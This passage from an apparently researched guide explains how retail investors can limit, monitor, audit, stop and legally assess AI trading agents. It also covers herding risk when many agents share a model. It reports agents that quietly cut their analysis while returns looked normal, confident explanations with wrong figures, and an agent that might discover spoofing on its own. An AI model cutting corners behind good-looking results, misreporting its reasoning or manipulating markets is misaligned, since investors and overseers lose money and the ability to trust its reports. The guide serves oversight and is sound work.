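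The firms also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Apollo's chief economist has warned that agents could move household cash from accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%, according to the National Law Review. Someone with $10,000 in emergency savings would earn an extra $390 a year by moving from 0.1% to 4%. Banks and brokers would lose cheap funding. The Daily Upside's *Schwab Shows No Wear from AI Agent Disruption in Robust Third quarter* notes that Schwab's interest income depends heavily on customers' low-yielding cash.

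JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which moves customers' money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). The bank evidently accepts automated transfers when it controls the software. Shared passwords are a real security problem, but a bank that wanted only to solve it could also offer agents a connection with strict limits on transfers.

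### The costs of asking and blocking

Approval protects an investor only if the investor reads the request. Suppose an agent requests approval for 250 orders a year and 1% of them are wrong. An investor who carefully reviews each order for two minutes will spend more than eight hours a year and find two or three errors. Someone who taps "approve" without reading will find none, but every trade is still recorded as approved by a person. Han calls approval "performative" when the reviewer can't follow the agent's reasoning or reproduce its decision.

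A second reviewer, like a second news source, helps only if it is independent of the first. Two partners who each catch 80% of wrong orders catch 96% together, but only if each answers before seeing the other's decision. The approval request should show the limit that the order exceeds and the portfolio before and after the trade, and the software should treat no reply as a refusal.

Armesto and Kolb propose measures that can show whether the agent asks too often or too rarely. One is the share of requests in which review changed the result or confirmed that approval was required. Another is the share of unauthorised actions that went ahead without a request. An agent that asks about everything scores perfectly on the second measure but saves its user little work. If the couple keep approving the same kind of small order after checking it properly, they can raise the limit for such orders.

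Limits can also delay trades that reduce risk. Two years before the purchase, the couple's account should hold about $43,000, and the mandate will cut shares from 35% to 20%. The agent would have to sell $6,450 in shares and buy the same amount of bonds. Because the $3,000 daily limit counts both sales and purchases, this would take five trading days, during which shares could fall. The couple can avoid the delay by exempting from the daily limit any sales they have both approved and the bond purchases that follow.

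A badly written ceiling on shares could block sales that would bring the holding back towards the limit. Suppose shares rise to 50% of a $21,060 account and the agent proposes selling $1,000 of them. Shares would still make up 45% of the account, so a rule that refuses any order leaving them above 43% would block the sale. The couple's ceiling therefore applies only to purchases.

A different drawback of the ring-fenced account is that the agent may have no information about the household's other investments. Suppose the agent manages $20,000 with 35% in shares, and one partner also holds $10,000 of their employer's shares in a workplace plan. The household then has $17,000 of its $30,000 in shares, or 57%. If all these shares fell by 35% and bonds held steady, the agent's account would lose about 12%, within the couple's limit, but the household would lose almost 20%.

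Giving the agent access to the other accounts would help it see this, but would also share more private data. Robinhood warns that customer data sent to an outside AI provider leaves the broker's security environment and falls under the provider's terms. The couple can instead list the approximate value and type of their other holdings in the mandate and update the list at each review. The agent can then take the employer's shares into account without being able to trade them.

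## Monitoring the agent and taking control back

Limits on orders stop single large mistakes, but an agent can stay within every limit and still manage the portfolio badly. Most investors would look for bad management in the returns, where it can take decades to show.

### Why returns are a poor alarm

Suppose an agent that picks stocks truly lags its benchmark by 2 points a year. Luck also moves its yearly result, typically by 8 points in either direction. Over T years some of the luck cancels out, and the average yearly difference has a standard error of 8/√T. A common test for a clear signal is a gap of two standard errors. The lag of 2 points reaches that size when 2 = 2 × 8/√T, so

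T = (2 × 8 / 2)² = 64 years

After 64 years, the agent would still have only about a 50% chance of failing the test, and in any single year it has a 40% chance of beating its benchmark. A 2-point lag would cost the couple about $3,900 by the time they buy the house.

Returns are more useful for monitoring the couple's actual plan, because their agent only has to match two index funds. If its yearly return typically differs from the funds' by 0.3 percentage points, a lag of 1.2 points a year (the cost of a $20 monthly fee) becomes detectable after (2 × 0.3 / 1.2)² = 0.25 years, or three months.

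Returns can also look normal after the process behind them has failed. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for portfolio agents, describes two agents that ran the same model on 3 November 2025. The full version considered about 128 signals, examined some 35 candidate investments and set explicit weights. A stripped-down version considered about 56 signals, examined no candidates and accepted a default portfolio with a one-line note. Fixed caps kept that portfolio safe, so returns were unaffected, and an investor watching only the account's value would have missed the difference. This is a single round that the researchers picked as an illustration.

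### What to watch instead

The couple can check the agent's conduct directly. The thresholds below apply if they have already cut shares to 35% and pay $1 a month for the model.

| What to watch | Normal month | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the mandate | None | One forbidden order reaches the broker, or the software refuses two |
| Exposure | 30% to 40% in shares | Outside that range, or more than 1 point from the expected figure |
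| Concentration | Two funds and a little cash | Any third holding |
| Turnover | One purchase of $530 | A third order, or a proposal to sell a fund bought in the last 30 days |
| Costs | About $1.27 | More than $2, leaving out trades that both partners approved |
| Data | Prices from the last trading day | An order based on an older price, or a deposit still in cash after three trading days |
| Reasons | The stated sum is right and leads to the order | One mismatch |

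The expected exposure is calculated from last month's holdings, the change in prices and the recorded orders. If the account's actual exposure differs, an order is missing from the record or a figure is wrong. Price changes alone rarely push the couple's portfolio out of its range. If shares make up 35% of the portfolio and bond prices hold steady, share prices would have to rise by 24% to bring that proportion to 40%, or fall by 20% to bring it to 30%.

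The mandate also requires a report when the account has fallen by 10%. The agent may not be at fault, so the couple should compare the fall with the market's. With 35% of the account in shares, share prices would have to drop by 29% to cause a fall that large. If they have dropped by only 10%, the account should be down about 3.5%, and a larger loss suggests that the account holds something the couple don't know about.

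An investor who holds individual stocks needs a stricter test of concentration than counting the companies held. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) identifies a failure in which a model strongly favours pairs of shares that move together but explains its choices one company at a time. If the shares of two chip makers are equally volatile and have a correlation of 0.9, holding 10% of a portfolio in each carries 97% of the risk of holding 20% in one.

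High turnover may mean the agent keeps reversing its own trades. According to *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), models can buy and then immediately sell because each decision starts from the current data, without a lasting record of the portfolio's state. A small change in the data or the wording can then turn a buy into a sell. At 0.05% per trade, moving a whole $20,000 account out of a fund and back once a week would cost $1,040 a year.

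*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tests whether an agent's frequent decisions improve its returns by replacing each day's portfolio with the one the agent held k days earlier and recalculating the returns. If the old portfolios do just as well, the agent's latest trades have added nothing, although this comparison also needs a long record.

In an account, an agent's failed response can look the same as a decision to hold. In a *CLQT* round on 16 June 2026, a model returned an empty value where the program expected a list. The program rejected the answer and kept the existing holdings. Trade notifications can't reveal this fault, so the couple need an alert when a deposit stays in cash.

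The couple should take these figures from the broker's app or statements, because an agent that misread its balance may repeat the error in its report. They should stop the agent at once if they find a forbidden order, an unexplained holding or a mismatched reason. The other alarms can wait for a review before the next deposit. If each of the seven checks gives a false alarm in 2% of months, the couple should average fewer than two false alarms a year.

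### A record of each decision

To investigate an alarm, the couple need to know what the agent had in front of it. At FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, warns that complicated reasoning over many steps can make an agent's results difficult to trace. A useful record of one monthly deposit would contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings |
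| Instructions | The full prompt, the mandate's version number and anything in the agent's stored memory |
| Sources | Monday's closing prices, fetched on Tuesday at 10:02; balances, fetched at 10:03 |
| Proposed order | $530 of the bond fund, because bonds are $359 below target and shares $171 |
| Checks | Size, asset, daily total and share in stocks: all passed |
| Executed order | Order number, time, price and amount |
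| Authority | Agent acted alone under the current mandate |

The last row matters if someone disputes the trade. Justin Fier of the security company Darktrace warns that defenders may not immediately know whether the person, the agent or an attacker acted (quoted in Alger, 2026, *Risks of Robinhood Using AI Agents to Trade, Make Purchases*). The record should include the agent's memory because it can change a decision even when the prompt stays the same.

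Robinhood's tools provide some of this material, including order history and warnings from simulated orders. Robinhood also logged prompts, outputs, memory and actions in the employee trial of its in-app agent. The couple should still keep their own copy, including records of refused orders and months without a trade. If they store a hash of each record somewhere the agent can't write, they can check whether anyone has changed the record. Firms may also be legally required to keep such records.

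### What a replay can establish

With a complete record, the couple can rerun the decision without access to the broker. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which studied repeated runs of two invented financial workflows, distinguishes replays on saved data from replays on new data. Running the agent on the saved prices and balances tests whether it repeats its decision. Running it on today's prices shows what it would do now, so a different order may be correct.

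If the couple replay the deposit ten times on the saved data and the agent picks the bond fund seven times, the original order was right but partly a matter of chance. An agent that picks the wrong fund in 20% of runs has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten replays.

The comparison should cover the steps the agent takes as well as the order it places. Two runs might both buy the right fund, even though one looked up the prices and balances it needed and the other looked up only the prices. An agent can also repeat the same unsupported statement in every run, so *Replayable Financial Agents* separates agreement between runs from faithfulness, which means that the information available in a run supports the statements in its output.

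These checks are needed even when the agent's explanation is persuasive. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found coherent explanations that contained misread figures, calculation errors and inconsistent data. The errors did not occur in every task, but they recurred across models and test periods. A program should recompute each number in an explanation and check it against the saved sources.

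Even an accurate explanation may not have caused the order. If the model writes the explanation after the order, it can't have influenced the order. An explanation written first can, but something else in the prompt, such as a familiar company name, may have influenced both. *LiveTradeBench* used a second model to label whether each explanation cited the portfolio, past prices or news. Such labels can help identify an agent that cites news on a day when it fetched none, but they can't show that the news it did fetch changed the trade.

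Replaying a decision with one fact changed is a better test. In the saved record, the agent's stated reason for buying bonds was that they were further below their target than shares were. The couple can change the balances so that shares are further below, then rerun the decision several times. If the agent still buys bonds in most runs, its stated reason doesn't explain its choice.

A replay can't prove that the original order was a good investment. It may also become impossible if the AI company withdraws the old model, so the couple should investigate alarms promptly.

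### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. In *TrustTrade* (2026), trading behaviour differed markedly among agents, whatever their design, depth of reasoning or sources. A new model version therefore needs to go through the 60 simulated months and the replay of saved decisions again before the three-month approval period begins.

If the agent starts using a new source, the couple should repeat the audit with and without it. If their goal changes, they should rewrite the mandate, adjust the alarms and test again whether the agent uses their facts.

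Rewording the prompt also counts as a change. Bug.hr's *Robinhood otvorio API za AI agente* describes an experiment in which the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. Nof1 found the models highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in their instructions.

Some changes may happen without notice, so before each deposit the couple's program can test the agent on five saved cases with known answers. In one, for example, a price is missing and the agent should ask about it. If the agent gets any case wrong, it needs the full test again before it trades.

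### Two Sigma and changes that nobody controlled

A known weakness in a trading model can go uncorrected for years, as happened at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades on computer models' forecasts. The case did not involve a language-model agent. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. The SEC also found that the firm failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

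The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises its later complaint against the modeller, who allegedly altered at least fourteen models in secret between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied other models' forecasts. He allegedly presented the forecasts as original while collecting millions of dollars in pay. The firm then allegedly traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies. If so, monitoring concentration and turnover might have exposed the problem earlier than monitoring returns.

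CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post from a professional body for investment managers, says the unauthorised changes went on for nearly four years. The SEC's complaint says they lasted about 21 months, while the vulnerabilities stayed open for more than four years. The post uses the case to illustrate "governance drift", in which people widen an automated system's limits to avoid interruptions and never tighten them again. It recommends tracking how often an agent operates near its limits and how often people overrule it.

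The couple could drift in the same way by raising the $1,200 order limit whenever approvals become tiresome. They can give each increase an end date, after which the old limit returns unless both renew the increase. Their checking program can also store a hash of the prompt and, if the prompt is edited, refuse all orders until both partners confirm the edit.

### Documented losses

Few losses caused by private traders' agents are reliably documented, and the best-known ones happened outside ordinary brokerage accounts. On 22 February 2026, a bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip and instead sent everything it held, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake*. The bot reported a loss of about $250,000. An OpenAI employee had started it with $50,000 less than three days earlier and told it to "make no mistakes".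 A monthly review could not have prevented the loss because the money left in a single transfer, so the couple's agent has no authority to move money out.

Jake Nesler, a software engineer, gave his agent about $30 to bet on Kalshi, a market for contracts on future events. It won about 60% of its trades on Bitcoin prices but eventually lost everything, he said in the Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026). A strategy can win most of its trades and still lose money. For example, if a contract costs 70 cents and pays $1, a 60% success rate loses an average of 10 cents per contract. The article also reports a 7% gain over 30 days, with drawdowns of up to 22%, but those figures come from a simulated account.

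Bug.hr reports that Nof1's models made a profit in only 6 of 32 measurements, but that was a company's experiment in 2025. Robinhood's September announcement gives the number of agent accounts but not their results. The scarcity of documented losses is therefore weak evidence of how customers have done.

### Stopping the agent

Robinhood warns that agents' strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", so the couple should know how to stop their agent before they need to.

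Customers should withdraw the agent's permission before cancelling its orders, because an agent that still has access could replace an order as soon as someone cancels it. Under the employee agreement, disabling Robinhood's in-app agent prevents new instructions but doesn't cancel orders the broker has already received. If approvals are off, a scheduled automation can keep trading until the customer pauses or deletes it. Customers who use an outside agent should disconnect it both at the broker and in the agent's own program.

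Next, they cancel any open orders by hand. Robinhood's *Cancel or replace an order* lists times when this doesn't work. Customers can't cancel an order for a fraction of a share between 9:20 a.m. New York time and the market's opening at 9:30. For regular-hours orders in Nasdaq-listed shares, the cutoff is 9:25. During a trading halt, requests to cancel fractional orders wait until the halt ends, and an order already sent to the market will then execute. The couple's $530 will usually buy a fraction of a fund share, so the 9:20 cutoff matters to them.

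Finally, they choose between freezing the holdings and selling them. Suppose the checks failed and the agent raised shares to 50% of a $21,060 account. Trades cost 0.05%, a sixth of the shares' value is untaxed gain, and the tax rate on gains is 15%.

| Choice | Trading cost | Tax | Loss if shares then fall 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze everything | $0 | $0 | $3,686, or 17.5% |
| Move the excess $3,159 into bonds | $3 | $79 | $2,580, or 12% |
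| Sell all shares and hold cash | $5 | $263 | $0 |

Freezing costs nothing at first but leaves the couple exposed to a loss beyond their 15% limit. Selling everything removes that risk but gives up about $25 a month in expected return compared with their 35% target. Selling only the excess suits them best. They will sell all their shares before buying the house, so they would otherwise pay most of the tax later, but the rate may be higher on shares they have held for a year or less.

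The couple can take a few days to decide. In a typical week, the excess shares would gain or lose about $70, which is close to the tax on selling them. If the agent has failed but the holdings still fit the mandate, they should freeze the account and invest the deposits themselves.

### Who can stop it and who can restart it

Either partner should be able to stop the agent without the other's approval. A needless stop that leaves one deposit in cash for a month costs less than $2 in expected return, while a delay could let a faulty agent keep trading. Because Robinhood's agent account belongs to one person, the other partner needs a separate way to stop the agent, such as a switch in the checking program that every order must pass.

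That program should also stop the agent automatically after a serious alarm, but it should never sell holdings automatically. If a faulty feed showed the share fund down by 50%, the account would appear to have lost 17.5%. Stopping the agent in response to that error would cost almost nothing, but selling could create a tax bill.

The couple can practice stopping the agent before it goes live. The agent places a small buy order at a price far below the market, so that the order stays open. One partner then disconnects the agent, checks that it can no longer trade, and cancels the order by hand.

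Both partners should have to approve any sale and any restart of the agent. Before they reconnect it, they should find and fix the cause of the alarm, then rerun the failed decision successfully. Until then, they can replace the agent with a monthly reminder to buy whichever fund is further below its target.

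## When many users share a goal and a model

The couple can stop their own agent, but not the agents of strangers who use the same model. If thousands of those agents buy the same stock at once, the combined order raises the price for everyone taking part, and someone has to decide which accounts get the better prices.

### What a shared order does to the price

Traders often estimate the effect of a large order with the square-root rule. The price moves by roughly the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's size relative to a normal day's trading:

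move = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the daily volatility, Q is the value of the order and V is the value traded on a normal day. Kohli (2026) sets the constant Y to 1 in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' money.

Suppose 15,000 accounts, a tenth of the number Robinhood reported in September, each put $500 into a stock that trades $20 million a day and has a daily volatility of 4%. The combined order is $7.5 million, or 37.5% of a day's trading. The price rises by about 2.4%, which is the 4% volatility multiplied by the square root of 0.375.

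Under the rule, the price rises fastest at the start, so the average buyer pays 1.6% above the starting price, which is two thirds of the full rise. That adds about $8 to a $500 purchase, compared with about 7 cents for an account that bought alone. The extra money goes to whoever sells to the agents, such as existing shareholders and trading firms. If the agents had no new information about the company, the price will tend to fall back, and the buyers will have overpaid.

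Predictable timing makes this worse. Suppose the stock trades at $50 and the agents always buy at 10:00 on the first trading day of the month. Another trader can learn the pattern from past prices, buy 10,000 shares at about $50.20 just before 10:00, and sell them to the agents at around $51, making about $8,000. US rules generally bar brokers from trading ahead of customer orders they know about, but an outsider who only infers the pattern doesn't break those rules.

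The couple's plan largely avoids the problem because it uses broad funds. If 15,000 such accounts each put $530 into a fund that trades $10 billion a day with a volatility of 1%, the combined order costs each account about 10 cents.

### Who gets which price

Now suppose one firm manages all 15,000 accounts and buys ten shares for each in a single order for 150,000 shares. The order fills at rising prices. The firm can allocate the shares to accounts in sequence, so that later accounts pay more, or charge every account the average price.

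| Accounts | First come, first served | Average pricing |
|---|---|---|
| First 5,000 | $50.47 a share | $50.82 |
| Next 5,000 | $50.86 | $50.82 |
| Last 5,000 | $51.12 | $50.82 |

The total cost is the same either way. The last group pays only $3 more than the average on a single purchase, but if the firm always fills the accounts in the same order, the same people lose $36 a year on twelve purchases. A random order would even this out over time. Average pricing equalizes the cost immediately and removes any reason to compete to go first, but an account that would have been first pays 35 cents a share more than it had to.

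The choice matters more if the order is only partly filled. With a price limit of $50.95, the firm could buy about 90,000 of the 150,000 shares. First come, first served would give 9,000 accounts all ten shares and the other 6,000 none, while a pro rata division would give every account six.

Human managers in the US follow conditions that SEC staff set out in a 1995 letter to the investment adviser SMC Capital. Before placing a combined order, the manager writes down which clients are taking part and how much each should get. The clients all pay the day's average price and share the trading costs in proportion. If the order fills only in part, the manager normally divides the shares in proportion too. Without the written record, a manager could wait until the end of the day to assign trades and give the ones that had already gained to favoured clients.

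In the European Union, a firm may combine orders only if this is unlikely to disadvantage any client overall, and it must warn clients that combining may work against them on a particular order. If the combined order includes the firm's own money and is only partly filled, clients normally get their share first.

Orders from outside agents aren't automatically combined and given an average price. Each agent sends its own $500 order, so the broker receives 15,000 separate orders. By default, the broker fills them in the order they arrive, so an agent that takes a minute longer to reason may pay more.

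### Experiments on herding

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff study, found less herding among language models than among people. Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat a laboratory experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing. Herding here means ignoring one's own signal to follow the earlier trades, a narrower meaning than many investors making the same trade.

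Hansen and Lee used four models in a trading game: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. In the first version of the game, the price fully reflects each trade, so herding is never profitable. In the second, the price adjusts slowly and herding can be profitable.

| Version | Followed own signal: people / AI | Made the same trade whatever the signal: people / AI |
|---|---|---|
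| Price adjusts fully | 46% / 61% | 19% / 9% |
| Price adjusts slowly | 51% / 97% | 12% / 0% |

When the models ignored their signals in the first version, they always traded against the crowd, partly by mistake. In one round, after four sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, a model with a bad signal bought. It calculated that a 30% chance of 100 was worth 30, but did not account for the earlier sellers probably having bad signals too. In the second version, models that were told in the prompt when herding was profitable herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A company that tunes its agents for profit could therefore undo much of their reluctance to herd.

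Herding has also appeared among agents trading real money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day event that the researchers' own company ran in early 2026. Users funded 3,505 agents, all running the same Qwen model, to trade twelve memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value depends mostly on attention. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same coin within an hour. The agents couldn't communicate, but each purchase raised the trading volume and price that the others saw. The researchers also counted 3,878 times when at least ten agents sold the same coin within ten minutes.

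They point out that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the coin, which they attribute to users' different settings and holdings. This is weaker evidence of balance than it sounds, because a period with 400 purchases and one sale would count. A follow-up paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that the average overlap between two agents' portfolios rose during the event from 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 means identical holdings.

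The follow-up also shows how an interface can cause herding. In the company's second group of agents, the program showed each agent a short list of assets, including the three that had gained most. Agents chose the third-ranked gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which had gained almost as much but wasn't in that part of the list. A broker that shows every agent the same "top movers" could steer them all to the same few stocks.

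### Acting alike without copying

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act alike even when they can't see one another's trades. Seven models each responded to 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and fair value, then measured how closely the remainders matched. More capable models had remainders that matched more closely, but sharing a provider made no significant difference.

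A standard formula shows why this matters. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents vary as a group like

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, close to what Ross and colleagues' figures imply, 15,000 agents are worth about two. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar measurement from a prediction market, where ten model forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

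Agents that act alike can make market prices more accurate or less. When Ross and colleagues put agents into a simulated market with a good estimate of fair value, prices followed that value more closely as the agents' share of traders grew. They then gave every agent the same eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. In a market of only agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders.

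These results can be consistent with those of Hansen and Lee, because their Federal Reserve experiment gave each trader a separate signal. If 15,000 agents each follow their own signal and 70% of the signals are good, about 10,500 buy and 4,500 sell, so net purchases are 6,000 × $500, or $3 million. If they all read the same article instead, all 15,000 buy or all 15,000 sell. The net order is then $7.5 million, two and a half times as large, even though no agent has copied another. If the article is wrong, they all make the wrong trade. Hansen and Lee say that they did not try to model a realistic market and left the risk of shared models to other research.

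Their four models are also old by now, and models differ in how readily they follow the crowd. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), agents saw how many others used each trading style. Qwen agents told to lean toward the crowd joined the majority on weaker evidence, while the other models mostly kept to the evidence. But some studies that point toward herding are also artificial. Real commentary is rarely unanimous, real investors don't all use one model, and memecoins give an agent little to go on except what others are buying.

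### Selling at the same loss limit

Agents that share trading rules can be more dangerous to the market than advisers that only share views. In Kohli's simulation, agents manage 5% of the stock market. Half of them cut their shareholdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve their holdings when an account falls by more than 15%. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trading pushed the market down by at least 1.4%. This was about 1.8 times the effect of robo-advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client monthly on staggered dates, though that ratio is imprecise. The effect grew with the agents' share of the market, to 2.2% when they managed 15%.

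In the Hindustan Times article, the former quantitative trader Irene Aldridge warns that agents searching the same public data could crowd into similar positions. This risk is older than language models, and the article compares it to August 2007, when several computer-driven funds rushed to sell at once and suffered deep losses.

Nobody knows how large the agents' share will become. Moomoo estimates that they will account for about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026, but that would be a far smaller share of trading across the whole market. Moomoo's figure also refers to trading volume, whereas Kohli's 5% refers to the value of the stock that agents manage.

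The couple's mandate has the same 15% threshold as Kohli's agents, but their agent stops placing orders at that point instead of selling. If thousands of others had the same rule, the rule would not add to a wave of selling.

### Three remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to stagger the orders. Suppose the 15,000 accounts spread their purchases evenly over five days. If the effect of each day's buying disappears overnight, the average cost per account falls from about $8 to $3.65. But if 5% of the accumulated buying pressure disappears each day, as Kohli assumes, the cost falls only to about $7.90. Random timing still helps by making it harder for others to trade ahead.

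Waiting two days for its turn lowers an account's expected return only slightly, but a stock with 4% daily volatility typically moves by almost 6% in that time, or about $28 in either direction on $500. The couple's broad fund typically moves by only about $7 over the same wait, so they lose little by choosing an unusual day for their deposit.

Using a variety of models helps less than one might expect. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends mixing models from different families with fixed optimisers so that one model's errors don't affect everything, and Okawa found that mixing different agents weakened their shared bias. But in Kohli's simulation, spreading clients across more providers changed market-wide selling by only 0.2%. It did limit the damage when one provider's model went wrong: the same false signal pushed the market down by 1.05% when it reached the 80% of agents on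 the dominant model, but by 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. The drawback is that some users would have to accept a less capable model, mostly for other people's benefit.

Platform-wide exposure limits cap the combined trades or holdings of all agents at a broker. If a broker limits agents' combined purchases of a stock to 10% of its daily trading, only $2 million of the $7.5 million order can go through on the first day. The price rises by about 1.3% that day instead of 2.4%. Each account gets $133 of stock and waits up to three more days for the rest, so the broker also needs a rule for dividing the capped purchases among accounts. A cap on sales would harm users more, because someone who needs the money for a house might be unable to sell. The broker could exempt sales that a person has approved.

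One broker's cap also can't cover agents at other brokers. Kohli proposes that platforms add up their agents' trades with a cryptographic method that reveals only the total. In a June letter from Rep. Foster's office, members of Congress asked the SEC whether it had evaluated herding by agents and whether it had required limits on positions and order sizes.

The strongest result in Kohli's simulation came from varying the agents' risk rules, spreading their trades over time and restricting their combined trading. Together, these measures cut the agents' effect on the market in the worst periods by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. Kohli is an independent researcher working alone, and the result depends on assumptions about how many agents sell automatically and how quickly prices recover. No broker has yet reported testing the combination with real customers.

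## Who is responsible for the agent's trades

Suppose the couple never installed a program to check their agent's orders. After reading an enthusiastic article, the agent sells $6,000 of the bond fund and uses the money to buy shares in a single chip maker, which the mandate forbids. The shares fall by 40%, and the couple lose $2,400, about four and a half months of deposits.

Whether anyone owes an investor compensation for an agent's trades depends largely on how the investor got the agent, even if the underlying model is the same. The investor may have connected it to the broker themselves, switched it on in the broker's app, bought it as an investing product from a technology company, or hired an investment adviser that uses it.

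Investors have no legal claim just because they lost money. If the agent had invested the monthly deposit as instructed and the market had then fallen, the couple would bear the loss under every arrangement. To recover the $2,400, they have to show that someone owed them a duty and breached it.

### Three duties in American law

Fiduciary duty is the strongest of the three. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a firm in the business of giving paid advice about securities must put its client's interests ahead of its own. It must learn about the client's situation and give advice that fits. It must also disclose its conflicts of interest clearly enough for the client to accept or refuse them. A contract can narrow the services the firm provides but can't waive the duty.

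Regulation Best Interest has applied to brokers since 2020. A broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer needs a reasonable basis for believing that the investment is in the customer's best interest, and may not put its own interests first. The regulation applies when the broker makes the recommendation and usually doesn't require the broker to monitor the account afterwards. It doesn't apply if the customer picks the investment without a recommendation.

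A broker must supervise its staff and business through a system designed to keep them within the rules. Brokers with direct access to the market also need controls against erroneous orders and orders beyond a customer's credit limit. These controls don't test whether an order suits the customer, so an unsuitable $6,000 purchase would normally pass if the cash was already in the account.

The table applies these duties to the chip trade. It is an interpretation of general law, because there is no known court ruling on a private investor's AI agent.

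| Where the agent came from | What the couple are owed | Who probably bears the $2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| They connected it | Proper order handling from the broker, and whatever the AI company's terms promise | The couple |
| The broker hosts it | The same, plus a best-interest duty if the agent's choice counts as the broker's recommendation | Open to dispute |
| A technology company sold it for investing | What the contract promises, plus a fiduciary duty if the company counts as an adviser | Open to dispute |
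| A registered adviser runs it | A fiduciary duty | The adviser, if the couple can prove a breach |

### An agent the user connects

Under Robinhood's terms for outside agents, customers assume all risk for the agent's trades, and the broker disclaims responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions, according to lawyers at Husch Blackwell writing on LexBlog. Robinhood treats the chip trade the same as one that a partner made by tapping "buy".

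The broker still has some duties to the couple. If it bought the shares twice or filled the order at a much worse price than the market offered, they could complain no matter who had placed the order. The Securities Exchange Act, the main law on brokers, also voids contract terms that waive compliance with it. But Regulation Best Interest gives the couple little help, because the broker recommended nothing. And if the couple gave the mandate only to the agent, the broker never saw it.

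A claim against the AI company would be difficult too. US courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the only harm is lost money, so the claim would depend mainly on the company's contract, and such contracts commonly limit liability. The couple would also have to show that the model caused the loss, while the company could blame an ambiguous instruction. A record of the decision would help them show the cause. Because the broker's agent account belongs to one partner, the other may have no contract to rely on.

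An agent can also harm other traders. In spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to give a false impression of demand. An agent trading futures might find that placing and withdrawing large orders moves the price in its favour. The US ban on spoofing depends on intent, and the user may not have known about the tactic. According to the Husch Blackwell lawyers, the futures regulator has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but it is unclear how that would apply to an agent that developed the tactic itself. They read Robinhood's terms as suggesting that the user would be responsible for any violation.

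### An agent hosted by the broker

Robinhood's newer agents run inside its own app. Roberts reports that the company does not consider hosting them to be financial advice, and that it sees an agent's suggestions and actions as being like something the customer learned from the internet or a friend.

This comparison is reasonable when the customer gives an exact order. An agent told to buy $200 of Ford stock adds no opinion about Ford. The comparison is weaker when the customer states a goal and the agent picks the investments. Unlike a friend, the agent can place orders in the customer's account. Robinhood also chooses which models and data services to offer, and it earns money when customers trade.

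Guidance from 2001 also counts against the company. In a notice about online brokers, FINRA's predecessor said that a broker makes a recommendation when its tool asks customers for their goal, age, finances and risk tolerance, then shows them particular securities they could buy to reach the goal. A broker does not make a recommendation by offering a search tool that lets customers sort stocks by their own criteria. An agent told to "invest this for a house in five years" is much closer to the first tool.

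Robinhood could argue that another company built the model and that the customer wrote the instruction. Regulators look at all the circumstances, including how closely a message is tailored to the customer and whether a reasonable person would see it as a call to act. The SEC has not publicly settled how this test applies to a hosted agent.

Responsibility for the agent's trades may depend on the approval setting. The agent's proposals resemble recommendations while the customer approves each trade, but turning approval off gives the agent something like discretion, which can lead to the stricter duty. A broker can give advice without being regulated as an adviser only if the advice is incidental to its brokerage business and the broker receives no special payment for it. The SEC said in 2019 that unlimited discretion over an account goes beyond incidental advice. Robinhood also charges for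 some of the models, so lawyers could argue over whether that charge is a special payment.

None of this matters if the law treats the agent as the customer's own tool, but that would lead to an odd result for customers. Robinhood runs its automated investing service through a registered adviser, and the service comes with a fiduciary duty. In the company's view, a customer who gives the same goal to a hosted agent in the same app would have no adviser.

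In the June letter from the Office of Rep. Foster, members of Congress raise the opposing concerns. They argue that investors reasonably expect long-standing protections when they trade through a registered broker. They worry that a model may not understand an investor's finances, time horizon or need for cash, and that the companies building agents have worked largely outside securities regulation. They also ask whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents will have to act in the user's best interest.

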